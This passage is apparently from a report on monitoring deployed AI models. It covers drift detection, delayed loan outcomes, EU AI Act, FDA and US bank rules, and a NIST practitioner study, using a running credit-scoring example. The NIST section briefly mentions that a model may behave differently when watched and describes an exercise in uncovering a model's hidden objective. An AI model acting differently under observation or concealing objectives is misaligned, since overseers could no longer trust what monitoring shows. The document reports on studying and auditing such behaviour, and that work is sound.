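Suppose the bank has 2,500 outcomes with an error rate of 8%, counting each approved loan that defaults as an error. The standard deviation is 0.54 percentage points, so the drift level is 9.6%. If the error rate among new loans jumps to 15.5%, as in the example above, DDM would typically declare drift after about 430 more outcomes. With a stable history of 25,000 outcomes, it would need about 1,200, because a longer history dilutes the new results more.

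ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced, avoids this by discarding old results. It keeps a window of recent outcomes and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the average error rates of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it drops the older part. In its simplest form, the limit is:

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

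Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the false alarm rate that the user will accept. Unlike DDM, the method has proven bounds on false and missed alarms, but they make it slow to signal drift. With δ = 0.01 and the same 2,500 old outcomes, this limit would require about 2,700 new outcomes to detect the jump from 8% to 15.5%. Tighter limits that use the variance of the errors need fewer.

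Both methods can raise an alarm when only the frequency of outcomes has changed, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* points out. Suppose a model flags 60% of people who will default and 10% of people who will repay. If defaults rise from 8% to 16% of cases, the model's error rate rises from 12.4% to 14.8%, although it still flags the same share of each group. An analyst can recognize this case by tracking those two shares separately. The bank still should not dismiss such an alarm, because it loses money on the additional defaults whatever their cause.

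To detect a vendor's update, which none of these monitors does well, the software company can keep a fixed set of bank statements with known incomes and run them through the reader every week. The statements and correct answers never change, so any difference in the results beyond the usual random variation must come from the system.

| Method | Change in inputs | Change in outcome frequency | Concept drift alone | Model update |
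|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI or Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each input | Yes, unless only combinations change | Often weakly | No | No |
| Kernel test on all inputs | Yes, including combinations | Often weakly | No | No |
| PSI on the model's scores | If the scores change | Often weakly | No | If the scores change |
| DDM or ADWIN on errors | If the error rate changes | Usually | If the error rate changes | If the error rate changes |
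| Fixed set of stored cases | No | No | No | Yes, if the set covers what changed |

### False alarms

Suppose the bank tests 50 inputs every day at the 1% level, which means that each test has a 1% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. In a year without any drift it will get:

50 × 365 × 0.01 ≈ 180 false alarms

If the tests are independent, they will raise at least one false alarm on about 40% of days. Staff who investigate an alarm every two or three days and find nothing will soon stop investigating.

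The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. At 0.02% per test, the bank would get about four false alarms a year, but an input would have to move roughly 44% further before its test raised an alarm. The calculation also assumes that nothing changes from day to day. If people who apply on Saturdays differ from people who apply on Mondays, a daily test will correctly detect a change every weekend, and the bank will learn nothing from it. Comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays solves this.

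DDM has a similar problem because it checks its limits after every outcome, which gives it thousands of chances a month to cross them by luck. Gama and colleagues ran it on census data from a single point in time, where nothing should drift, and it never raised an alarm, which is encouraging but covers only one dataset. To find a monitor's false alarm rate, an examiner can ask the bank to run the monitor on old data in shuffled order, which removes any real trend.

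### Outcomes that arrive late or never

DDM was designed for settings where the correct answer arrives soon after each decision, but lenders wait much longer. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a usual definition of default as three missed payments in a 12-month cycle, so a bank can't fully check a month's loans until a year later.

If defaults in the middle band double in January 2028, the bank will have complete results for that month's loans in January 2029. By then it will have approved another year of loans on the same estimates. At 600 additional defaults a month, the total is 7,200 over the first 12 months. The bank can get an earlier sign by counting borrowers who miss their first or second payment, but only if early missed payments still predict later defaults as they did before. A change in the economy can alter that relationship too.

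The bank refuses 2,000 people a month and never learns which of them would have repaid, so any error rate it calculates from its own loans covers only the people it lent to. If the model becomes too lenient, defaults eventually rise and the bank notices. But the model may also become too harsh, for example because newcomers without a local credit history have become more likely to repay. The bank's figures don't show these additional mistakes, and its default rate may even fall.

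Lenders have three partial remedies:

- They can assume that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as approved ones with the same recorded facts. This fails if loan officers refused people for reasons that nobody recorded, or if nobody with those facts got a loan.
- They can ask a credit bureau whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. Those loans may have had different amounts and interest rates, and some people will have found no other lender.
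- They can approve a small random sample of the people they would normally refuse. With 1% of them, the bank would make 240 such loans a year. If 30% defaulted, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way.

The random sample is the only one of these that gives direct evidence. It costs money and means lending to some people who cannot afford the loans, so the bank would have to keep the amounts small.

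### Estimating performance without outcomes

Several methods are meant to estimate a model's current accuracy from unlabelled cases, meaning cases without known outcomes. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that no such method can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary model without an assumption that determines the new P(y | x), the probability of each outcome given the inputs. This holds even if the old joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(x, y), and the new distribution of inputs, P(x), are known perfectly, because the same credit applications are compatible with many different patterns of default.

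The most common assumption is covariate shift, under which P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. The analyst can then reweight old cases by the ratio of the new P(x) to the old one, which gives more weight to the kinds of applicant that have become more common. For the move from 20/60/20 to 35/50/15, reweighting gives the 6.7% default rate among approved loans calculated above. If the default rate in the middle band doubled at the same time, the true rate would be 12.6%, and the method would show an improvement even though the bank's results had become much worse.

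The reverse assumption, label shift, is that the frequency of outcomes changes while P(x | y), the mix of applicants within each outcome, stays the same. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the two assumptions produce different error rates from the same data, so an analyst can't trust either figure without knowing which assumption applies.

Sometimes the data can rule out label shift. Suppose 30% of the old loans in the high-risk band defaulted. Then 22.4% of the people who repaid were in the low-risk band, compared with 3.2% of those who defaulted. Under label shift these two percentages stay the same, so the low-risk band could hold at most 22.4% of applicants, even if nobody defaulted. It now holds 35%, so something else must have changed.

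Garg and colleagues also propose a method, Average Thresholded Confidence, that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence in its answers. If the model gets 90% of the validation cases right, the analyst finds the confidence level that 90% of all validation cases exceed. If only 84% of new cases exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 84%. On image and language benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It would not detect the doubled defaults in the middle band, because the applications, and therefore the model's confidence, are the same as before.

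AESIA recommends a related method, confidence-based performance estimation, for classifiers when the true outcomes are missing. The method estimates performance by adding up the model's own probabilities. If the model estimates a 10% chance of default and the bank approves the loan, the method counts that decision as 90% likely to be right. The result is only as good as those probabilities, so this method also fails under concept drift, and AESIA should have stated that limit in its recommendation. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied such methods under strong assumptions about where a change comes from. It tries to handle changes in the population and faults in the data together.

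These estimates can help detect problems caused by a change in the mix of applicants a year before the outcomes are known, but they are poor evidence that a model still works. If the bank shows an examiner an accuracy figure for last month's loans, she should ask whether it is based on any observed defaults.

### How models age

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) is the most cited evidence that models get worse with time. The researchers applied four standard types of model to 32 datasets and found degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. The datasets covered next-day weather in Basel, patient delays at four hospital facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports, and the closing prices of 11 stocks. For each combination, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they trained the model on one year of data, tested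 it at a random later date, and divided its squared error by the error at the start.

Some models got worse gradually. Others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In others, the typical error stayed about the same while the worst errors grew. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after about a year while a linear model stayed accurate. A lender therefore can't set a retraining date from the data alone.

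The 91% figure deserves less weight than it usually gets. None of the models was deployed, all of them predicted quantities such as temperatures rather than making decisions, and 26 of the 32 datasets were about flights or stocks. The researchers kept only combinations of model and dataset that performed well at first, so performance had more room to decline than to improve. The figure also doesn't measure how much performance declined.

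Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. This is hard to accept as stated. The expected error of a fixed model depends only on P(x, y), so if it rises, P(x, y) must have changed. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes, but not those with slow ones. Stock prices, for example, tend to grow, and a random forest can't predict a price above the highest one in its training data. Their results do show that drift too modest to alarm anyone can ruin one model and leave another unharmed.

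### Changes in hosted language models

A bank that rents a language model also has the problem that the vendor can change it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) drew public attention to this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. They attribute part of the fall to GPT-4 having become less likely to reason step by step when asked.

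Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less able. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. On such a test, a model that can't identify primes scores 100% if it always answers "prime" and 0% if it always answers "composite". The later figures include composite numbers, but 51% is still about what a model would score on an evenly mixed set by always giving the same answer. The vendor had changed the model's behavior, which may matter as much as a loss of ability to customers whose software depends on that behavior.

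The study also compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different, so it could not show whether a model changes while its label stays the same. *ChatLog* (2023) criticised the reliance on a few fixed versions and recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every day or every month. A later project tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because the testing cost $5 a day.

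*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. It sends the model the letter "x" and requests one token (a word or part of a word), along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the method compares averages over many requests. In tests on five small open models, it could detect a single step of additional training, but it had trouble detecting a common lightweight form of training that changes a model very little. Monitoring one model hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a small benchmark.

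They then monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of these were in models whose weights are public, for which a customer might expect the most stability. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

Chauvin and colleagues had no record of the true changes, so they reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over the roughly 375,000 endpoint-hours monitored, hourly tests at the 1% level would have produced about 3,700 false alarms. The strict threshold probably missed small changes. Some of the 37 reported changes may also have been new hardware or software rather than a new model, and at least one looked like a superficial change in how the system splits text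 into tokens. When the researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of the two that declined, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

The method also needs access to the probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace provided. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies the same problem for a customer with no special access to the model. It tests for changes such as further training or the removal of some parameters, and aims to keep false alarms, missed changes and monitoring costs low.

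Neither method measures whether the model has become worse at its task. A small change in the probabilities after the letter "x" might have no effect on the statement reader, or might make it miss carer's allowances twice as often. When either method detects a change, the software company still has to run its stored bank statements through the reader to find out which has happened.

Public evidence on credit models in use is harder to find because lenders seldom publish their monitoring results. An outsider can test a hosted language model for a few cents, but only the lender has the applications, scores and repayments needed to tell whether its credit model has drifted.

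## What must happen when performance changes after release

Suppose 3% of the bank's new borrowers normally miss one of their first two payments, but 5.8% of those who borrowed in January 2028 did. A drift detector can raise an alarm, but the loan model will keep approving and refusing people until somebody acts. How well they respond depends largely on what the bank and the software company decided in advance.

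### From measurement to action

| Step | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Plan | Check missed payments every month; the head of credit risk may restrict or stop the model |
| Baseline | 3% of new borrowers miss one of their first two payments |
| Threshold | 4% |
| Alarm | 5.8% of January's 8,000 borrowers |
| Diagnosis | Missed payments have doubled in the middle-risk band; the reader still finds the right incomes in the stored bank statements |
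| Decision | Refuse the riskier half of the middle band until the company has retrained the model |
| Record | The date, the evidence, the options considered and who decided |
| Report | Tell the company, which may have sold the same model to other banks, and the authorities where the law requires it |

With 8,000 loans a month, chance would almost never raise the figure from 3% to 4%, so the alarm is worth investigating. The right response depends on the cause. If the bank's payment system had failed for two days, borrowers would appear to have missed payments they tried to make, and the bank could accept the figure and leave the model alone. If a vendor's update had caused the problem, the company could restore the old version. Here borrowers' behaviour has changed, so the model needs new data.

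January's default figures won't be complete until 2029, so the bank must either wait to retrain the model or retrain it on early missed payments. In the meantime, the bank can restrict the model by refusing applicants in the riskier half of the band. If 28% of the 3,000 people in that half would now default, the bank would refuse 2,160 people a month who would have repaid. Loan officers could instead review all 3,000 cases. At 20 minutes each, this would take 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time officers. Withdrawing the model altogether would require even more staff, or an older model that still works.

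### A hospital turns off its sepsis alert

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off an alert that warned staff when a patient seemed likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert used a model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision after nurses became concerned about the number of alerts as COVID-19 patients arrived.

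In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee, attribute the excess alerts to a change in the patient population, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before the pandemic, a fever was a useful sign of bacterial infection, but by April many patients had a fever because of a virus.

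*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with those in the three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. These counts don't show how many alerts were false, since severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis.

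The committee had the authority to stop the model, which is the part of the loop that organisations most often leave vague, and used it quickly. But it was nurses who raised the alarm. A daily count of alerts per patient would have shown the change without any outcome data.

The model's baseline performance was also weak. In a separate study of Michigan patients from 2018 and 2019, it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. A team that monitored only for change could have found the model stable throughout that period.

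### Monitoring under the AI Act

The amended Article 72 of the AI Act, published online by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The data must allow them to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness. The article sets no interval or threshold, and providers choose their own. Their monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an authority can check what a provider promised to measure and whether it did.

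The software company needs the bank's repayment records for this, but Article 72 only refers to data that deployers "may" provide. Article 26, in the European Commission's online copy, requires a deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to inform the provider where relevant. But a bank meets this monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, which may not produce the figures the company wants. The company's contract should therefore require the bank to supply repayment data every month.

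The bank must suspend the system, and tell the company and the authority, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act sets no numerical threshold for this either. A rise in defaults that mainly costs the bank money might not qualify, but a pattern of wrongly refusing people from abroad probably would. Article 20 requires a provider with reason to think its system no longer complies to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.

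The 2026 amendment weakened the planning step. The original Act required the Commission to adopt, by February 2026, a binding template for monitoring plans with a list of what they must contain. The amendment replaces this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers wanted companies to be able to adapt monitoring to their own organisation, which is reasonable because a loan model and an exam-marking system need different measurements. But a binding list could still have required every plan to include a baseline, a threshold and the name of someone who can stop the system.

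### Reporting serious incidents

A provider must report a "serious incident" to the authority of the country where it happened. The term covers a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives these deadlines, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

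| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

These deadlines are outer limits, and the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. If the company wants to experiment with a faulty loan model, it should work on a copy and keep the original.

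Under the 2026 amendment, the report now generally goes to the Commission's AI Office if the same company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. Exceptions include systems that financial institutions provide. The software company built its loan system on another developer's model, so it would still report to a national authority.

A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider first, and immediately. If it can't reach the provider, the deployer must report the incident itself. Under the Commission's draft guidance, this duty applies once the provider has failed to answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the draft appeared on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI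 incidents*, 2025).

Incident reporting suits sudden failures better than drift. If a loan model wrongly refuses a few more newcomers each month, there may never be a day when anyone "becomes aware" of an incident. The bank's default figures won't reveal the problem either, because they leave out the people the model refused. In credit scoring, the incidents that matter most under the law are therefore among those that ordinary monitoring is least likely to find.

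### When a repaired model counts as a new one

Once the company has retrained the loan model, it must determine whether the new version needs a new conformity assessment before release. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. For systems that keep learning after release, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

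It is unclear whether this exemption covers a company that retrains its model every quarter and releases a new version, since the recital describes systems that adapt automatically. The company can also argue that planned retraining is not a substantial modification, because it foresaw the change in the first assessment. The company would be sensible to write down in advance which data it will use, which parts of the model may change and which tests the new version must pass.

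Systems that learn from their own decisions may also fail to correct their errors. Suppose the model estimates that 30% of newcomers without a credit history will default, when the true figure is 12%. The bank's cut-off is 20%, so it refuses them all. No newcomer gets the chance to repay, so the model never receives the data that would correct its estimate. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce such feedback loops as far as possible. An examiner could ask where the new training data come from and which applicants are missing from them.

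The amendment also gives some companies a reason not to repair their models. A model already on the market when the high-risk duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. If such a model drifts, a thorough repair could bring it under the whole Act, including a conformity assessment, while a small adjustment or no repair would not. The Commission could reduce this problem by stating, in the guidelines it must write on substantial modification, that routine retraining on recent data is not a significant design change.

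### Planned changes to US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed the idea of planned changes further. A December 2022 law lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application to market a device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that manufacturers describe planned modifications, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and how updates reach users.

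For example, the maker of a sepsis alert might plan to retrain it once a year. The maker could promise to release a new version only if it detects at least as many cases as the current one on a fixed test set and raises no more false alerts. Suppose the retrained model detects 82% of cases instead of 80%, but raises false alerts for 14% of patients without sepsis instead of 12%. Some doctors might prefer the new version, but the maker can't release it under the plan.

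The main difference from the AI Act is that an outside body reviews the criteria first. In the EU, a credit-scoring company carries out its own conformity assessment, so it both writes and approves its list of planned changes. It could write "retraining on new data" and leave itself almost unlimited room to change the system, at least until an authority inspected the file.

A manufacturer with a change plan may still not notice that its device has got worse. In January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA recommended plans for monitoring performance after release. In September 2025, it asked the public which measurements work in practice, where the data should come from and what should trigger a response.

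Manufacturers already have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. As in the EU, a gradual loss of accuracy may never produce an event that anyone recognises as reportable.

### Bank models in the United States

From 2011, US banks followed SR 11-7, a supervisory letter that called for a review of each model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) shows that the regulators also rescinded the 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

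The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves most decisions to the bank. Monitoring should establish whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. If results stay outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. How often the bank checks depends on the model, its importance and the available data. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

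The guidance keeps a useful idea from the old letter, "effective challenge", meaning that experts independent enough to be objective should question a model throughout its life and have the standing to get it changed. An examiner could test this by asking for a case where a reviewer's objection delayed or stopped a model.

The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so in the loan example a wrongly refused applicant matters mainly for what the refusal costs the bank, although lending discrimination law still applies. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so it would cover the scoring model but not the statement reader, even though the reader's mistakes go straight into the score. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

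| | EU AI Act | US medical devices | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The provider | The manufacturer; the FDA reviews the criteria in a change plan | The bank |
| How often to check | No fixed interval | No general interval | No fixed interval; at least yearly until 2026 |
| Who is told | The authority, after a serious incident; the provider, by the deployer | The FDA, after deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | People inside the bank; the guidance creates no duty to notify a regulator |
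| Which changes can go ahead | Those the provider planned in its assessment, and others that are not substantial | Those in an authorised plan, and others too minor to need a new application | Any, under the bank's own policy |

In all three regimes, the organisation that profits from the model sets the threshold that triggers an alarm. This is hard to avoid because that organisation knows the model best. But the FDA's review of change plans shows that an outsider can at least examine some of these thresholds before release.

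### What practitioners told NIST

The most detailed account of how monitoring works in practice comes from Rao and colleagues at NIST, whose March 2026 report is numbered AI 800-4. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and a larger one with 157 people. (The report gives the total as over 250, although these figures add up to 216.) They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring:

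| Category | Question | Example of a difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers are missing or late |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality for the people using it? | Users ignore requests for feedback |
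| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when someone is watching |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Rules change and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm may be spread too thinly for any one person to notice |

The workshops focused more on human factors than the papers did, and less on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting how people use these systems. That is plausible, though the participants were not a random sample.

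Participants repeatedly asked for standards. They said it was often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, and what to do about an anomaly. Different uses also need different measurements, which makes it hard to build common tools. Missed payments are an obvious measure for the loan model, but an office assistant that writes emails has no equivalent.

Some participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Without a baseline, a team can report that a system is 85% accurate but not whether it has got worse. Correct labels are often just as hard to obtain after release. One paper in the review describes them as frequently "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", and the bank has this problem with defaults.

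Customers may also not want to pay for monitoring, developers are under pressure to release quickly, and a company that reports its own incidents exposes itself to lawsuits and bad publicity. Developers may not know how customers use their models, and customers can't inspect the models' internals. The report cites an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

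Participants did not agree on who should monitor or how often. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" This is also unclear in the three regimes above.

The report records what practitioners think and does not test any monitoring method. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the anonymous quotations come from notes and are nearly, but not exactly, word for word. The report concentrates on generative AI, although many of the difficulties it describes also apply to older kinds of model. It is good evidence of which problems practitioners notice, but weaker evidence of how common those problems are.

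### How many systems anyone monitors

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025), from the US health department's technology office, is a survey that relies on hospitals' own accounts of their practices. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, up from 66% a year earlier. Among those users, 82% said they evaluated models for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% said they evaluated or monitored models after introducing them.

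The 79% figure counts hospitals, so it does not distinguish a hospital that checks one of its ten models from one that checks all ten. A single evaluation a month after launch would also not have caught what happened in Michigan in 2020.

Monitoring appears to be less common across industries than in hospitals. In a 2025 survey by Pacific AI, 48% of organisations said they monitored AI systems in use for accuracy, drift and misuse. Among small companies it was 9%. The true share is uncertain because Pacific AI sells AI governance software, which gives it an interest in showing a gap, and because the two surveys asked different people different questions. Even in the hospital survey, about a fifth of hospitals that use predictive AI had no such check.

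### When acting on an alarm changes the evidence

One workshop participant asked NIST's team how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect drift monitoring. The question is hard because an organisation that responds to an alarm also changes the data it will use to judge the model.

The bank's restriction is an example. When defaults in the middle band doubled, the default rate among approved loans rose from 8% to 15.5%. Suppose the riskier half of that band now defaults at 28% and the safer half at 12%. If the bank stops lending to the riskier half, it approves 2,000 low-risk applicants, of whom 40 default, and 3,000 from the safer half, of whom 360 default. That is 400 defaults among 5,000 loans, which returns the default rate to 8%.

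The alarm stops, but the model still estimates a 6% risk for people who default at 12%. The bank also gets no new data on the riskier half, which it needs to retrain the model or decide when to lift the restriction. A manager who looks only at the overall rate may conclude that the problem is over.

A useful medical alert can look like a failing one. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat them all and prevent 15 cases. The records then contain 25 cases among 100 alerts, so the measured precision has fallen from 40% to 25% because the alert worked. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new model will underestimate the risk that the warning signs indicate.

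In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated retraining a model on data that its own use had changed. They used data from about 130,000 intensive care admissions. After one retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, which is the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. The size of the effect in real hospitals would depend on how often doctors act on a prediction and how much their actions help.

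The bank can avoid the worst of this by comparing predicted with actual defaults in each band separately. That would show an actual default rate of 12% against an estimate of 6%, whatever the overall rate. It can also keep lending to a small random sample of the riskier half. A hospital can't ethically withhold treatment from patients it believes have sepsis, but it could introduce a new alert in some wards before others and compare the two groups of wards.

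Both should record the date and nature of every intervention next to the performance figures. Otherwise, an examiner who sees the default rate fall from 15.5% to 8% in April 2028 can't tell whether the model was repaired or the bank stopped lending to 3,000 people a month.

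## Combining separate measurements into one judgement

By the spring of 2028, the bank has a robustness report on its loan model, a record of drift and interventions, and a file showing who is accountable for the model's decisions. Someone still has to decide whether the bank should keep using the model.

Suppose an examiner scores each record from 0 to 1. The model passes 95% of its robustness tests and 95% of its monthly drift checks. But when the examiner picks 100 refusals, the bank can explain only 20 of them from its records. The model's scores are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20. Another model scores 0.70 on all three.

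### Weighted scores

A weighted score multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃, where the weights add up to 1

With equal weights, both models score 0.70, although the bank can't explain four in five of the first model's refusals. The average doesn't show this because a high score on one property makes up for a low score on another. But the model's tolerance of typing errors doesn't help an applicant whom the bank refuses without explanation.

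| Rule | First model (0.95, 0.95, 0.20) | Rival (0.70, 0.70, 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Half the weight on accountability | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Minimum of 0.60 for each property | Fails | Passes |

The geometric mean, here the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, penalises uneven results, but high scores still partly make up for low ones. Giving accountability more weight also separates the models, but the examiner then has to justify the weight. The result also depends on what she counts. If she had counted refusals with a complete log entry instead of refusals the bank could explain, the first model might have scored 0.90 on accountability and 0.93 overall.

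Equal weights are common in practice. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an index that scores AI models from 0 to 100 on four equally weighted dimensions. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, proposes a "trustworthiness level" that combines many requirements into one signal, so that a minor drop in accuracy need not count against the whole system. Such a signal could help a bank follow one model over time. But a formula that can offset a small drop in accuracy may also offset a collapse in accountability if everything else improves. Bunzel reports accuracy and robustness separately when comparing image classifiers, because any single figure would hide information.

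### A minimum for each property

The alternative is to set a minimum for each property and fail any system that misses one. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessors, has such a rule. An assessor may not call an application trustworthy if an unacceptable risk remains in any dimension where the need for protection is medium or high. If the remaining risks are smaller but not negligible, the assessor must determine whether they come from a conflict between properties and whether the chosen priority is well justified.

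Requiring a minimum score on each test would reject the first model, but it can also reject good ones. If a sound system has a 95% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has an 86% chance of passing three tests and a 60% chance of passing ten.

Setting a minimum for each property requires a larger sacrifice when the properties conflict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an informal theorem that, for some kinds of data, a classifier can be very accurate by combining many weak clues, but any robust classifier, meaning one that resists attack, has to ignore those clues and accept lower accuracy. Suppose a credit bureau record correctly predicts repayment for 85% of applicants, and 101 small details on the application form each do so for 60%. If the details are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time. A dishonest broker can change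 all the details but not the bureau's record. A model that withstands the broker has to rely on the record, so it is about 13 percentage points less accurate on honest applications.

Real image classifiers show a similar trade-off. Bunzel compared 184 attack-resistant models with ordinary models of the same or a related design. On average, the resistant models were 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. For about half of the resistant models, Bunzel had to use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the range was 4 to 14 points. On ImageNet's unaltered photographs, the most accurate of the 30 resistant models reached about 81.5%, while the best ordinary model reached 91%. A buyer who required 85% accuracy on those photographs would have had to reject all 30 resistant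 models.

The gap has narrowed as training methods have improved, and Tamponi and colleagues note that some model designs handle the conflict better than others. But *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. This evidence concerns images and deliberate attacks, and a loan model with 20 inputs may lose much less. The software company should therefore measure the loss on its own model before it accepts or rejects a minimum.

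### An assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers have long written such cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Suppose the bank repairs its record-keeping, so that it can now explain 96 of 100 refusals, and then makes this claim:

*The loan model is fit to score this bank's consumer loan applications until next year's review.*

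Three narrower claims support it:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Why the evidence is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| The model copes with the faults that occur at this bank | Accuracy falls by five points when the credit bureau field is empty; the limit is six | The bank's fault records show that bureau outages are the most common fault |
| The bank would notice if the model got worse, and would act | A monthly count of early missed payments, with an alarm at 4% | The alarm went off in 2028 and the bank restricted lending |
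| The bank can explain a refusal | 96 of 100 refusals explained | The examiner chose the refusals at random |

A critic might object to the second claim. The bank sees repayments only from people it lends to, so it can't tell from its monthly count whether the model has become too harsh. This objection is a rebuttal, and the bank has to answer it with evidence or change its claim.

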